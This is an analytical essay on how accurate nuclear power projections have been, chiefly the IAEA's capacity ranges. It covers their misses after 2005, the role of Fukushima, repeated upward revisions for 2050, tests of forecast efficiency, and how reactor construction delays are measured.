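These editions gave figures for 2010, 2020 and 2030, but not for 2015 or 2025. In the table below, the ranges for those two years, marked "c.", assume steady growth between the years the IAEA published. The figures for the 2000, 2005 and 2006 editions come from the IAEA's history of its projections, and those for the 2010 edition come from the edition itself. The first figure in the bottom row includes idle reactors, and the second uses the IAEA's current count.

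| Edition | 2010 (GW) | 2015 (GW) | 2020 (GW) | 2025 (GW) | Outcomes within range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 366–417 | c. 333–469 | 300–520 | – | 3 of 3 |
| 2005 | 380–395 | c. 398–456 | 416–516 | c. 417–578 | 0 of 4 |
| 2006 | 381–390 | c. 402–455 | 423–520 | c. 419–600 | 0 of 4 |
| 2010 | – | c. 416–469 | 453–550 | c. 500–677 | 0 of 3 |
| Actual | 375.3 or 370.9 | c. 380 or 360.5 | 392.6 or 369.8 | 396.8 or 377.1 | |

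On either count, every outcome fell within the 2000 edition's range and below the ranges of the other three. The 2007 to 2009 editions' ranges for 2020 were almost certainly too high as well, because the low case for that year was already too high in 2005 and had risen further by 2010.

The eleven misses are better seen as one large misjudgement, made around 2005 and then repeated, because the three editions are closely related and the interpolated years add almost no new information.

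The misses for 2010 were small, at about 1% with idle reactors counted, but the ranges were strikingly narrow. The 2006 edition's range for 2010 was only 9 GW wide, little more than the 8.2 GW that Japan lost when the 2007 earthquake shut a single plant. For 2020, the range was 220 GW wide in the 2000 edition but only 100 GW wide in the 2005 edition. If the 2005 edition had kept its midpoint but used the earlier width, its range would have been 356 to 576 GW, which includes the outcome. The IAEA had raised its range too far and also made it too narrow.

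Projections of generation were less accurate. The 2006 edition projected that reactors would produce 2,782 to 2,842 TWh in 2010, but they produced 2,630 TWh. Output had still not reached the low end of that range by 2025, when it was about 2,700 TWh. For 2020, the low case was 3,102 TWh in the 2006 edition and 3,314 TWh in the 2010 edition, 22% and 30% above the actual 2,553 TWh. The pandemic reduced output that year, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

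### The IAEA's claim about its own record

When the IAEA published its 2025 edition, the trade magazine Modern Power Systems quoted the agency as saying that over the past decade nuclear power had "remained within the range of projections described in prior editions". Whether this is true depends on which editions and target years are meant, and the statement does not specify either.

The claim is true of the 2000 edition but false of the 2005, 2006 and 2010 editions for 2020, the only target year in the past decade for which they gave figures. The 377 GW the agency reported for the end of 2024 was below all three low cases for that year, and adding the suspended reactors would not have closed the gap.

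The agency may have meant only editions published during the past decade, after it lowered its low case. That reading makes the claim more plausible but much weaker. In IAEA (2020), for example, the low case falls to 363 GW by 2050 and the high case rises to 715 GW. Today's capacity lies between those figures, but almost any outcome five years after publication would, and 2050 is still a quarter of a century away.

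Editions from just after the Fukushima accident were probably too high as well. In the low case of its 2012 edition, the IAEA projected that capacity would grow from 369 GW at the end of 2011 to 456 GW in 2030. Steady growth between those figures would have brought capacity to about 410 GW in 2020 and 433 GW in 2025, well above the actual figures on either count.

### How much of the error was due to Fukushima?

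The Fukushima accident happened in March 2011, seven months after the IAEA published its 2010 edition. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors that year, and its capacity fell from 20.5 GW at the end of 2009 to 12.1 GW at the end of 2011. Japan's listed capacity fell only from 46.8 to 44.2 GW, but its output dropped from 263 TWh in 2009 to 156 TWh in 2011. Output kept falling as more reactors stopped for inspection and did not restart. The 2012 edition warned that published data might not distinguish reactors that were supplying electricity from those merely connected to the grid.

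A simple way to estimate the effect on the scores is to blame the accident for every gigawatt that Japan and Germany lost between 2009 and 2020. Counting idle reactors, Japan lost 15 GW and Germany, which had about 8 GW left in 2020, lost 12 GW. Adding these back gives a world total of about 420 GW in 2020. (Starting from the count without idle reactors gives the same total, because it adds back more for Japan.)

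An outcome of 420 GW would have been within the 2005 edition's range, 3 GW below the 2006 edition's and 33 GW below the 2010 edition's. The accident can therefore account for all of the 2005 edition's miss and nearly all of the 2006 edition's. It explains less than half of the 60 GW by which capacity fell short of the 2010 edition's low case. If idle reactors are left out, it explains about three-fifths of that edition's shortfall.

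Even this is generous to the 2010 edition, as its regional figures show. The actual figures below include idle reactors.

| Region | End of 2009 (GW) | 2010 edition's range for 2020 (GW) | Actual in 2020 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 113.3 | 122–128 | 110.2 |
| Western Europe | 122.7 | 93–129 | c. 105 |
| Far East | 77.9 | 148–179 | 106.2 |
| Rest of the world | 57.9 | 90–114 | c. 71 |
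| World | 371.9 | 453–550 | 392.6 |

Western Europe, which includes Germany, ended up 12 GW above its low case. Germany already had a policy to phase out nuclear power before the accident, and World Nuclear News (2008) reported that the IAEA's low case assumed such policies would stay in place. The low case therefore already allowed for large closures in the region, so Germany's closures cannot explain why the world total fell below the low case. Only Japan's 15 GW can help explain the shortfall, and it accounts for about a quarter of it.

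Most of the rest came from reactors that the IAEA expected but that were not finished in time. The Far East would have had only 121 GW in 2020 even if Japan had kept its whole 2009 fleet, 27 GW less than in the low case. Outside Western Europe, capacity grew by 39 GW between 2009 and 2020, or by 54 GW with Japan's losses added back, compared with 111 GW in the low case. Even if all 51 GW under construction at the end of 2009 had been completed and no reactors had closed, world capacity would have reached only 423 GW, 30 GW below the low case.

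Comparing projected and actual generation gives a similar result and avoids having to decide how to count idle reactors. Output in 2020 was 761 TWh below the 2010 low case. Japan and Germany together generated 391 TWh in 2009. Both still produced some nuclear power in 2020, but even losing all of that 2009 output would explain only about half of the gap.

The accident may have slowed building in other countries as well. The 2012 edition mentioned delayed or cancelled projects and the cost of new safety rules, but it also cited the financial crisis, cheap gas and weak electricity demand. Nobody can cleanly divide the shortfall among these causes. The IAEA's first estimate of the damage was modest: its 2011 edition cut the low case for 2030 by 8% and the high case by 7%, and argued that the reasons for interest in nuclear power had not changed.

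The IAEA's experts later cut their low projection for the Far East but left the high one almost unchanged. The 2010 edition projected that the region would have 197 to 267 GW of nuclear capacity in 2030. Two years later, the range was 147 to 268 GW, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA foresees continued growth in nuclear capacity*. The 50 GW cut was larger than the capacity of Japan's entire fleet before the Fukushima accident, so the experts had presumably also lowered their expectations for new reactors.

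### Did other publishers do better?

The IEA seems to have been about as optimistic as the IAEA. Toke (2025), in *How the IEA is still grossly biased against renewables*, writes that the central scenario of the *World Energy Outlook 2010* projected that nuclear generation would rise by 46% between 2009 and 2023, when it was no higher in 2023 than in 2009. Toke's article is a polemic published in Nuclear Monitor. The IEA normally gives figures for years ending in 0 or 5, so the 46% figure presumably comes from a chart or from interpolation and should be treated as approximate.

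It is plausible, though. Growth of 46% from the 2,558 TWh the IAEA recorded for 2009 would give about 3,730 TWh in 2023. Interpolating between the 2020 and 2030 figures in the IAEA's 2010 edition gives roughly 3,530 TWh in the low case and 4,590 TWh in the high case. The IEA's scenario would therefore have been near the bottom of that range. Toke is also right that output was roughly flat, since it was only 4% above its 2009 level even in 2024. An error of more than 40% over 14 years is large for a central case.

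The EIA was more cautious. According to Nuclear Engineering International, its 2005 outlook projected 401 GW for 2015 and 422 GW for 2025. Both figures were about 6% too high if idle reactors are counted, and 11% or 12% too high if they are not. The outlook also projected 3,270 TWh of generation in 2025, which was about 21% too high. Its reference case for 2025 was close to the IAEA's low case from the same year. This suggests that a reader in 2005 would have done better to treat the IAEA's low case as a central estimate, though even that would have been somewhat too optimistic.

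The World Nuclear Association's 2007 market report had a much wider range for 2030 than the IAEA's. World Nuclear News' *IAEA report predicts nuclear growth* gives the association's lower, reference and upper scenarios as 285 GW, 529 GW and 730 GW. The article calls the IAEA's projections "broadly consistent" with these, but that is true only of the upper half, because the IAEA's low case was 447 GW. The 2030 outcome will very probably fall within the association's range and outside the IAEA's. The association allowed for a shrinking fleet, which the IAEA's range no longer did, but its reference scenario was still far too high.

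### A sceptic's forecasts

Michael Dittmar, a physicist at ETH Zurich, argued at the time that the "nuclear renaissance" was not happening, and made forecasts of his own. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (Dittmar, 2009) used a World Nuclear Association list that had seven reactors starting up in the rest of 2009 and eight in 2010. His update (Dittmar, 2011) reported that two had started in all of 2009 and five in 2010. Three of those five were on time by the association's early 2007 schedule, and the other two were one or two years late. In September 2010 the association's general list still showed four more reactors starting that year, although its country pages had already moved them to 2011.

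The 2009 list therefore had more than twice as many reactors starting up as actually did. Dittmar's own forecasts had a mixed record.

| Dittmar's expectation in 2009 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Output of 2,575 TWh in 2009, then a fall of about 1% a year | 2,560 TWh in 2009, then a rise to 2,630 TWh in 2010 |
| Output in 2015 within 10% of the 2008 level of 2,601 TWh | About 2,440 TWh, 6% lower |
| Output of 2,350 TWh in 2015 if the recent decline continued | About 2,440 TWh |
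| Up to 100 reactor closures in ten years | 106 closures in the 20 years from 2005 to 2024 |
| Uranium production of 45,000–47,000 tonnes in 2009 | 50,772 tonnes |

Dittmar's forecast of 2,350 TWh for 2015 was only 4% too low, largely because Japan's output fell from 263 TWh in 2009 to about 4 TWh in 2015 after the Fukushima accident. Without that loss, world output in 2015 would have been around 2,700 TWh, and the forecast would have been 13% too low. Dittmar had extrapolated from a two-year dip that had ended by 2010, and he overestimated how many old reactors would close. Official plans for uranium were more accurate than his forecast. He had considered Kazakhstan's planned increase unrealistic, but the country met it almost exactly.

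Dittmar's forecast that output would stay within 10% of its 2008 level was sound with or without the accident. It was close to a no-change benchmark and came from simple arithmetic. He counted the 48 reactors then under construction, allowed five to ten years to finish them, and assumed they would run as well as existing ones. They would add about 300 TWh a year, so even with no closures the world could generate at most 2,900 TWh a year between 2015 and 2020. The IAEA's low case for 2020 was 3,102 TWh in the 2006 edition and 3,314 TWh in the 2010 edition. Anyone with the IAEA's public list of construction sites could have worked out in 2009 that its low case for 2020 depended on reactors not yet under construction.

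## What can be learned from repeated revisions?

Between the 2006 and 2010 editions of its projections, the IAEA raised its low case for 2030 from 414 to 546 GW. By 2018 it had cut that figure to 352 GW, according to World Nuclear News' *Investment needed to maintain nuclear's growth, says IAEA*, and its high case for 2030 was down to 511 GW. The 2018 range was therefore entirely below the 2010 range, so at least one of them will miss the actual 2030 figure.

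Following one target year through successive editions shows when forecasters changed their minds, and by how much. The comparison only works if every figure refers to the same year. The IAEA's highest headline figure rose from 992 GW for 2050 in the 2025 edition to 1,284 GW for 2060 in the 2026 edition. The IAEA raised its high case for 2050 by only 53 GW, and the other 239 GW is growth projected between 2050 and 2060.

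### Should revisions be predictable?

Suppose a forecaster publishes a forecast of 100 GW but expects to raise it to 110 GW next year. The forecaster already has reason to think 100 GW is too low and should publish 110 GW now. Forecasters who use all their information revise only when they learn something new, and they can't know in advance whether it will raise or lower the forecast. Their past revisions should therefore not help predict the next one.

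The economist William Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this idea into a test. Nordhaus called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available at the time, and weakly efficient if it makes full use of past forecasts. Franses (2019), in *Professional Forecasters and January*, gives the usual formula, which in slightly plainer notation is:

revision(t) = α + β × revision(t − 1) + error(t)

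Here revision(t) is the change from the previous edition to the current one. If β is 0.5, a 40 GW increase tends to be followed by another of 20 GW. Efficient forecasts have a β of zero. If they are also unbiased, α is zero too, because forecasters who raise their figure by 50 GW in a typical year could predict the next increase.

Nordhaus found that revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests of forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, which covers about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982, suggests that forecasters absorb news slowly and dislike large, sudden changes.

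Other forecasters have done better. Messina, Sinclair and Stekler (2014), in *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?*, checked whether revisions by the US Federal Reserve's staff predicted the errors that remained afterwards. Forecasters have reacted too little to news if outcomes tend to be higher than forecasts they have just raised, and too much if outcomes tend to be lower. Messina and colleagues found no sign that the staff reacted too little and a few cases where they reacted too much.

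Franses shows that a change of target year can distort the test. Each January, economists switch to forecasting growth in a new calendar year. None of the 13 countries or regions Franses studied had a significantly positive β when those January changes were included, but 12 did when they were left out.

### US forecasts for 1980

Goodman and Krymm listed eight forecasts of what US nuclear capacity would be in 1980. The actual figure was 51.8 GW, according to the EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2011*. The no-change benchmark in the table below is US capacity at the end of the year before each forecast.

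| Year of forecast | Forecast for 1980 (GW) | Revision (GW) | Signed error | No-change benchmark (GW) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 | – | −23% | 0.4 | 0.77 |
| 1964 | 75 | +35 | +45% | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| 1966 | 95 | +20 | +83% | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 1967 | 145 | +50 | +180% | 1.7 | −0.86 |
| 1970 | 150 | +5 | +190% | 4.4 | −1.07 |
| 1971 | 151 | +1 | +192% | 7.0 | −1.21 |
| 1972 | 132 | −19 | +155% | 9.0 | −0.87 |
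| 1974 | 102 | −30 | +97% | 22.7 | −0.73 |

The earliest forecast was the most accurate. It was made 18 years ahead, when the country had less than 1 GW of nuclear capacity, and was off by 12 GW. The 1970 forecast was made only ten years ahead and was off by 98 GW.

From 1967 on, every forecast for 1980 missed by more gigawatts than the assumption that the United States would never open another reactor. That assumption was unrealistic for a young industry with plants under construction, and its log error was larger than that of any of the forecasts. But even in 1974, six years before the target date, the forecasts were still off by at least a factor of two.

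Forecasters had good reasons to raise their figures at first. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1962 report projected 5 GW for 1970, and the United States reached 7 GW. Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, reported that utilities announced plans for about 6 GW of new nuclear capacity in all of 1965 and about 25 GW in the first nine and a half months of 1967.

There was bad news too. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a large federal utility, had calculated in 1966 that nuclear power would be clearly cheaper than coal at a new site in Alabama. By June 1967 its estimate of the cost of nuclear power had risen 15%, and it considered the two about equal in cost. General Electric had admitted that its early reactor contracts were still hurting its earnings. The Commission raised its forecast the most during this period, in May 1967.

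The Commission published ranges of 60–90 GW in 1964, 80–110 GW in 1966 and 120–170 GW in 1967, and the figures of 75, 95 and 145 GW are their midpoints. As Resources pointed out at the time, the top of each range tended to become the bottom of the next. The outcome was below all three ranges.

In October 1967, American reactors that were operating, under construction, on order or announced totalled 58 GW, 13% more than the capacity that existed in 1980. Adding up known projects would therefore have predicted 1980 capacity far better than the official forecast did, but partly by luck. A similar count at the end of 1974, covering reactors operating, under construction or on order, came to 232 GW, more than four times the 1980 capacity.

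Applying Nordhaus's test to the seven revisions gives a β of about 0.67, so each increase tended to be followed by another about two-thirds as large. With only six pairs of revisions, the standard error is 0.46, and the result could easily be due to chance. The formula also does not account for the gaps between forecasts, which vary from one to three years. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, recommends pooling several target years when there are few revisions for each. That would help less here because forecasters usually revise their figures for 1980, 1985 and 1990 together and for the same reasons.

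Economists often interpret a positive β as a slow reaction to news, which implies that forecasters should have moved further in the same direction. Doing so in 1967 would have made the forecast even worse. The forecast was already too high in 1964, and the forecasters overreacted by raising it four more times. They then underreacted when lowering it, cutting it by 19 and 30 GW when they needed to cut it by about 100. Predictable revisions are a sign that forecasters are using information badly, but they don't show whether the forecast is too high or too low.

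### The IAEA's projections for 2050

The IAEA has published projections for 2050 since 2010. The table starts with the 2018 edition because the recent increases would look different if it started where they began.

| Edition | High case for 2050 (GW) | Revision (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 748 | – |
| 2019 | 715 | −33 |
| 2020 | 715 | 0 |
| 2021 | 792 | +77 |
| 2022 | 873 | +81 |
| 2023 | 890 | +17 |
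| 2024 | 950 | +60 |
| 2025 | 992 | +42 |
| 2026 | 1,045 | +53 |

The low case has risen faster in percentage terms. It was 363 GW in the 2020 edition, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA forecasts doubling of nuclear capacity by 2050 in 'high case'*. In 2022 it was still roughly level with the existing fleet, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *IAEA projects increase in nuclear’s growth for second year in a row*. Power Technology, a trade website, gives 514 GW for the 2024 edition. The IAEA then raised the low case to 561 GW in 2025 and 641 GW in 2026. The 2026 figure is most of the way up the range the agency published in 2020, so its cautious case is now close to what its experts considered ambitious then.

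The existing fleet hardly changed over this period. The capacity the IAEA reported fell from about 393 GW in the 2020 edition to 377.1 GW in the 2026 edition, but only because the agency had reclassified idle reactors. If idle reactors are counted the same way in both years, capacity grew by between 4 and 7 GW from the end of 2020 to the end of 2025, while the high case for 2050 rose by 330 GW and the low case by 278 GW.

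The reclassification also makes the projected growth look larger than it is. In the 2025 edition, the IAEA starts from 377 GW in operation. The low case adds 320 GW of new plants and removes 156 GW of old ones, which gives 541 GW, 20 GW less than the published 561 GW for 2050. The high case adds 676 GW and removes 81 GW, which gives 972 GW, again 20 GW less than the published figure. World Nuclear News put suspended reactors at 19.7 GW that year, so the experts apparently assumed that all of them would return. Uprates could also explain the gap, but it would be odd for them to add the same amount in both cases. If the 2050 figure includes idle reactors, the starting figure should too, which lowers growth in the low case from the reported 50% to 41%.

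### Six increases in a row

The IAEA's longer history is better evidence that its revisions come in runs than the recent six increases in a row are by themselves. The agency mostly raised its projections in the late 2000s. ANS Nuclear Cafe described the 2021 increase as the first since the Fukushima accident, and the agency has raised its projections every year since. If each revision were as likely to be up as down, six increases in a row would have a 1 in 64 chance, but that exaggerates how surprising they are because people noticed the run and then started counting from its first year.

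Real news may explain much of the recent run of increases. The IAEA's 2026 edition cited the energy crises since 2022 and renewed interest from the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, according to Hunt. The 2024 edition, with an increase of 60 GW, was the first after the pledge to triple nuclear capacity. Separate pieces of good news can arrive several years in a row, and forecasters who respond promptly to each one will keep raising their figures without making any error. New government announcements also tend to raise the high case, even if nobody thinks all the plans will succeed. But the energy crises cannot explain the increase of 77 GW in 2021, which came before them.

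The experts may also be adjusting slowly, as they seem to have done after Fukushima. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear capacity could more than double by 2050, says IAEA* reports that the agency was still attributing lower projections in its 2017 edition partly to national policies that followed the accident six years earlier. Some of those policies may have been new, but others had been public for years. If the experts are now responding just as slowly to good news, the next edition will probably be higher again, and the increase would be justified.

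Shared enthusiasm would produce the same pattern. The IEA raised its nuclear outlook in November 2026 and also cited the energy crisis, according to World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026). This is only weak confirmation of the IAEA's revisions, since the two agencies do not work in isolation. A month earlier, the Associated Press quoted Grossi, whose agency produces some of the best-known projections, telling the UN General Assembly that projections "have shifted dramatically upward". If governments set higher targets because projections are rising, and experts raise the high case because targets are rising, both can rise for years without any reactor orders.

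The low case is more informative here because it does not rely on national targets, so announcements alone should barely move it. Yet it rose by 80 GW in 2026, more than the high case did. Either the experts found many more firm projects and licence renewals in a single year, or they became more willing to believe plans they already knew about. The IAEA could show which explanation is right by publishing how much of each revision came from new projects, delayed reactor closures and changed judgements about existing plans.

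Earlier runs of increases had mixed results. The American forecasts for 1980 and the IAEA's low case for 2030 rose much too high, but the EIA's five increases for 2020 brought its projection to within 5% of the outcome, counting idle reactors. The EIA had started well below the capacity of the existing fleet and was mainly correcting its assumptions about closures. Some of the IAEA's increase since 2020 may be a similar correction, since its low case also started below existing capacity. That can account for about the first 30 GW. The rest depends much more on new reactors, which the forecasts that rose too high had overestimated.

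### Why the test does not fit a low and a high case

Nordhaus's test applies to an expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The IAEA publishes only a low and a high case, without probabilities, so a revision could reflect a new view of the future or a different idea of what "low" should mean.

The test would not suit the low and high cases even if they had probabilities attached. Suppose a forecaster expects 600 GW in 2050 and gives an 80% chance that the outcome will be between 400 and 800 GW. Ten years later the forecaster still expects 600 GW but knows more, and narrows the range to between 500 and 700 GW. The low figure has risen by 100 GW and the high figure has fallen by the same amount. Both revisions were predictable, but neither was a mistake.

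Something like this may have happened in 2019. World Nuclear News' *IAEA report says global power demand requires large increase in nuclear* reported that the high case for 2050 fell by 33 GW while the low case rose by 15 GW, and the IAEA said its projections contained fewer uncertainties than before. A narrowing range can't explain the changes since then, because it would have lowered the high case. The experts, or the assumptions they work from, have become more optimistic.

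The midpoint of the IAEA's range rose from 539 GW in 2020 to 843 GW in 2026, but it is not necessarily an expected value. The agency has never said that it considers the midpoint likely, and publishers that give a best estimate may put it elsewhere in the range. In 1967, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission's "most likely" figure was about 150 GW, slightly above the middle of its range.

The regression reveals little about the high case. The persistence is in the average revision, which has been +55 GW a year since 2020, and β does not measure that average. The six increases since 2020 give a β of −0.23, which seems to show no persistence, but including the revisions of 2019 and 2020 changes it to +0.17.

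### Which edition should count?

How accurate a forecaster appears can depend on which edition of its forecasts is checked. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1962 forecast underestimated American nuclear capacity in 1980 by 23%, but the official forecast made in 1970 was almost three times too high. Using the last edition before the target year favours the publisher, because most of the reactors that will count are already running by then, while using the first edition may reward a lucky guess.

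It makes more sense to choose the horizon to suit the decision the projection was meant to inform. A utility that needed ten years to plan and build a plant for 1980 would have relied on the 1970 forecast, which had an error of 190%. A company that could expand a fuel factory in six years would have used the 1974 forecast, which was 97% too high. A fair record gives the error at several such horizons.

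A publisher that revises its projections often enough can claim to have been right about nearly any outcome by citing whichever edition turned out right. The IAEA's 2010 and 2018 ranges for 2030 together cover every outcome from 352 to 803 GW, except for a gap between 511 and 546 GW. Its 2020 and 2026 ranges for 2050 overlap and together cover 363 to 1,045 GW.

Repeated revisions are harder to notice when each edition replaces the old figures. Hunt's report on the 2026 edition compares the new high case with the previous year's, an increase of 5%, but the increase since the 2020 edition is 46%. The IAEA has also changed the end year. In 2010 it extended its projections from 2030 to 2050, explaining that countries new to nuclear power were interested in the longer term and that many of their reactors would open only after 2030. The reason was sensible, but the extension meant nobody could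 check the headline figure for four decades. The 2026 edition moved the end year again, to 2060.

Anyone patient enough can reconstruct the series from the old editions, but readers shouldn't have to. Goodman and Krymm printed the earlier American forecasts for 1980 in the same article as their own projections. The IAEA could likewise print its earlier projections for 2030 and 2050 on a single page of its annual booklet.

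## How late are reactors, and how should lateness be measured?

The near-term part of any projection depends on when builders finish the reactors they have already started. Builders' schedules are the obvious source for those dates, but they have a poor record, though how poor depends partly on the measure. The French utility EDF now expects the first reactor at Hinkley Point C in south-west England to start up in 2030. That is more than twelve years later than it promised in 2007 and about five years later than it expected when the project won approval in 2016. Measured against EDF's 2024 estimate, the reactor is either one year late or on time.

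### When the clock starts and stops

The IAEA's *Nuclear Power, Tomorrow and Yesterday* (2009) counts construction time from the first major placement of concrete to grid connection. Licensing and site clearance may take years before the first concrete. After grid connection, owners usually test a reactor for some months before declaring it in commercial operation.

The choice of end date can change a reactor's measured delay by more than a year. Olkiluoto 3 in Finland was due in 2009 under its contract. It joined the grid in March 2022, 13 years late, and entered commercial operation in May 2023, 14 years late. The UK Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026), a parliamentary report on a planned plant of the same design, puts delays to such reactors at up to 14 years, which is consistent with counting to commercial operation.

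American studies have measured construction time in several other ways. *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, published by the Energy Information Administration (EIA) in 1986, counted from the start of site preparation to commercial operation. Earlier researchers had counted from the construction permit to the first loading of fuel, or from the day the utility announced the plant. The EIA objected to starting at the permit because utilities could do much of the work before they had one. At some sites, workers had put in 20% of the total labour hours before the permit was issued.

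GAO's *Nuclear Construction Times for the Second and Subsequent Plants* (1979), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that government data overstated construction times for every reactor at a site after the first, presumably because all the reactors at a site were given the same start date. The times for later reactors would then include time the builder spent working on the first. Many cost analyses of the time used these figures to project that nuclear power would keep getting more expensive.

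Construction time also differs from slippage, which is the delay beyond the planned schedule. A reactor that takes ten years to build is on time if its builder planned for ten, while one that takes seven is two years late if its builder planned for five. Slippage matters more for checking a projection, because a forecaster who knows that a country builds slowly can allow for it.

### One plant, six baselines

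Slippage is the difference between the actual completion date and the date expected at a specified earlier time. For Hinkley Point C, it can be measured from at least six such times. The table below uses an assumed start-up date of mid-2030 for the first reactor. Where EDF gave only a year, the table uses the middle of that year, except for 2025, where it uses the end.

| Baseline | Start-up date given | Slippage (years) | Years to go, as expected then | Years to go, as expected now |
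|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDF's promise, April 2007 | Before Christmas 2017 | 12.5 | 10.7 | 23.2 |
| Approval, September 2016 | 2025 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| First concrete, December 2018 | End of 2025 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 11.5 |
| Revision, May 2022 | 2027 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| Revision, January 2024 (best case) | 2029 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Revision, February 2026 | 2030 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

*Hinkley Point C Is Late* (Watts, 2026) gives the 2007 promise, and World Nuclear News' *EDF highlights Hinkley Point C's positive impacts* gives the 2018 and 2022 entries. The schedules hardly improved between 2016 and 2022 when slippage is measured against the time that remained. At approval, at first concrete and again in 2022, the remaining work was going to take about one and a half times as long as EDF thought. Measuring slippage in years makes the schedules appear to improve, because the number of years shrinks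 with each later baseline.

Sources differ on whether the latest revision to Hinkley Point C's schedule is a delay. Construction Management's *Hinkley Point C hit by delay and cost hike* describes it as a 12-month delay caused by problems with electromechanical work. Nuclear Engineering International quotes EDF's chief executive as saying that 2030 is within the 2029 to 2031 range the company has given since 2024. World Nuclear News treats 2030 as the base case EDF announced in 2024, which would mean no slippage since then. The cost estimate has risen from £18 billion at the 2016 launch to £35 billion, according to BSS's *UK's Hinkley Point nuclear plant costs raised to £35 bn* (2026).

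The first-concrete date is slightly uncertain too. World Nuclear News gives December 2018, while Watts writes that workers first poured concrete in 2017. The difference probably depends on whether first concrete means the reactor's own base or earlier structures on the site.

Hinkley Point C may open later than 2030 because Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, wants EDF to create salt marshes before the plant starts generating, according to a press report reproduced in nuclear-news' *Hinkley Nuclear plant could be delayed again by demands to protect fish* (June 2026). A boring machine at the site has finished a 620-metre tunnel for returning fish to the sea, according to World Nuclear News' *Hinkley Point C completes 620-metre tunnel for fish* (2026).

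The right baseline for measuring a delay depends on what is being judged. For the decision to build, it is the estimate at approval, because ministers and investors relied on that estimate. For an agency's projection, it is the schedule that was current when the agency published.

### The EIA's study of American plants

Six baselines for one reactor can't show whether such slippage is normal. The EIA's 1986 study followed 75 American plants whose construction began between 1966 and 1977. Utilities had regularly reported their expected completion dates to the government, so the EIA could see what the utilities expected at each stage of the work. The study left out turnkey plants, which contractors had sold at a fixed price, because their reported costs did not reflect the actual cost of building them.

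The table gives average times in months from the start of site preparation to commercial operation. The plant counts come from the study's matching cost table.

| Construction began | Plants | Expected at the start | Expected when half complete | Expected when 90% complete | Actual | Overrun from first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 52 | 65 | 82 | 91 | 75% |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 55 | 72 | 91 | 107 | 95% |
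| 1970–71 | 12 | 59 | 92 | 110 | 132 | 124% |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 65 | 96 | 115 | 131 | 102% |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 68 | 105 | 123 | 132 | 94% |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 74 | 95 | 100 | 112 | 51% |

On average, weighted by the number of plants, utilities expected construction to take 60 months, but it took 116. Their estimates were still 32 months too short on average when the work was half done, and 14 months too short when it was 90% done. Excluding financing charges and inflation, costs were 2.1 to 3.8 times the first estimates, depending on the group.

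The revisions were also highly predictable. The EIA recorded estimates at five stages, from 0% to 90% complete. In all six groups, the average estimate rose at every stage, and the actual average was higher than the last estimate.

Utilities learned to allow more time, but too slowly. They allowed 52 months for the earliest plants and 74 for the latest. The plants begun in 1966 and 1967 took 91 months, so most of them were finished by 1976. Utilities starting work in 1976 and 1977 could have looked up how long those plants took, yet they expected to finish 17 months faster.

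Construction times rose partly because reactors got bigger. The EIA estimated that a 25% larger plant took about 18% longer to build. But utilities knew the size of their plants before they started, so size alone does not explain why the estimates of construction time were wrong.

The last row looks encouraging, with a shorter construction time and a much smaller overrun than the rows above it. The EIA also found that, other things being equal, construction times lengthened by 3% a year for plants begun before 1972 and shortened for those begun later. It suggested that the industry might have been learning, but listed the cause as an open question.

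A likelier explanation for at least part of it is that the EIA's sample included only plants that utilities expected to open by the end of 1986. A plant begun in January 1976 could take at most 132 months and still be in the study, and one begun in December 1977 at most 109. The sample therefore left out slower plants from those years, such as Seabrook in New Hampshire, which started construction in July 1976 and entered commercial operation in August 1990, 169 months later. Adding Seabrook to the group of five raises the average from 112 to about 122 months.

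The EIA knew it had left out some expensive plants. It checked its results by adding those due in 1986 to a sample that ended in 1985, and concluded that the bias was very small. But this extended the sample by only one year and still left out all the slowest plants. The EIA also assumed that eight reactors that were only about 90% complete would finish on schedule, although its own table shows that estimates made at that stage were usually too short.

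American plants of this period are not typical of the world either. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* notes that research on construction costs had focused almost entirely on American and French plants, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s. The EIA's study is good evidence that schedules across a whole industry can be wrong by a factor of two, but not that they always are.

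### Reactors that never finish

An average over completed plants leaves out every reactor that owners gave up on. *L'énergétique nucléaire*, a 1987 article by Char and Csik in the French edition of the IAEA's bulletin, lists the number of reactors started each year but, according to a note below the table, omits those whose construction had been cancelled or suspended. The table has 29 starts in 1976 and 15 in 1977. The IAEA now counts 43 and 23, so about a third of the reactors begun in those two years are missing from the 1987 list. Some of the difference may come from corrected dates, but most of it is presumably abandoned plants. The omission also moves the peak in construction starts from 1976 to 1975.

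Average delays for newer plants can also leave out unfinished reactors. American utilities began building four Westinghouse AP1000 reactors in 2013. Two of them, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, opened about six years late. The other two, at the V.C. Summer site in South Carolina, remain unfinished because their owners stopped work in 2017. An average over completed reactors would put the delay at about six years and exclude the two at V.C. Summer.

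Reactors still under construction cause a different problem, because nobody yet knows how long they will take. Suppose a country has started eight reactors. Four took 5, 6, 7 and 9 years from first concrete to reach the grid, and the other four are still unfinished after 3, 8, 10 and 12 years. The median for the finished reactors is 6.5 years, but three of the unfinished ones have already taken longer than that. Treating the unfinished reactors as if they were completed today gives a median of 7.5 years for all eight, which is still too low because each unfinished reactor will take more time.

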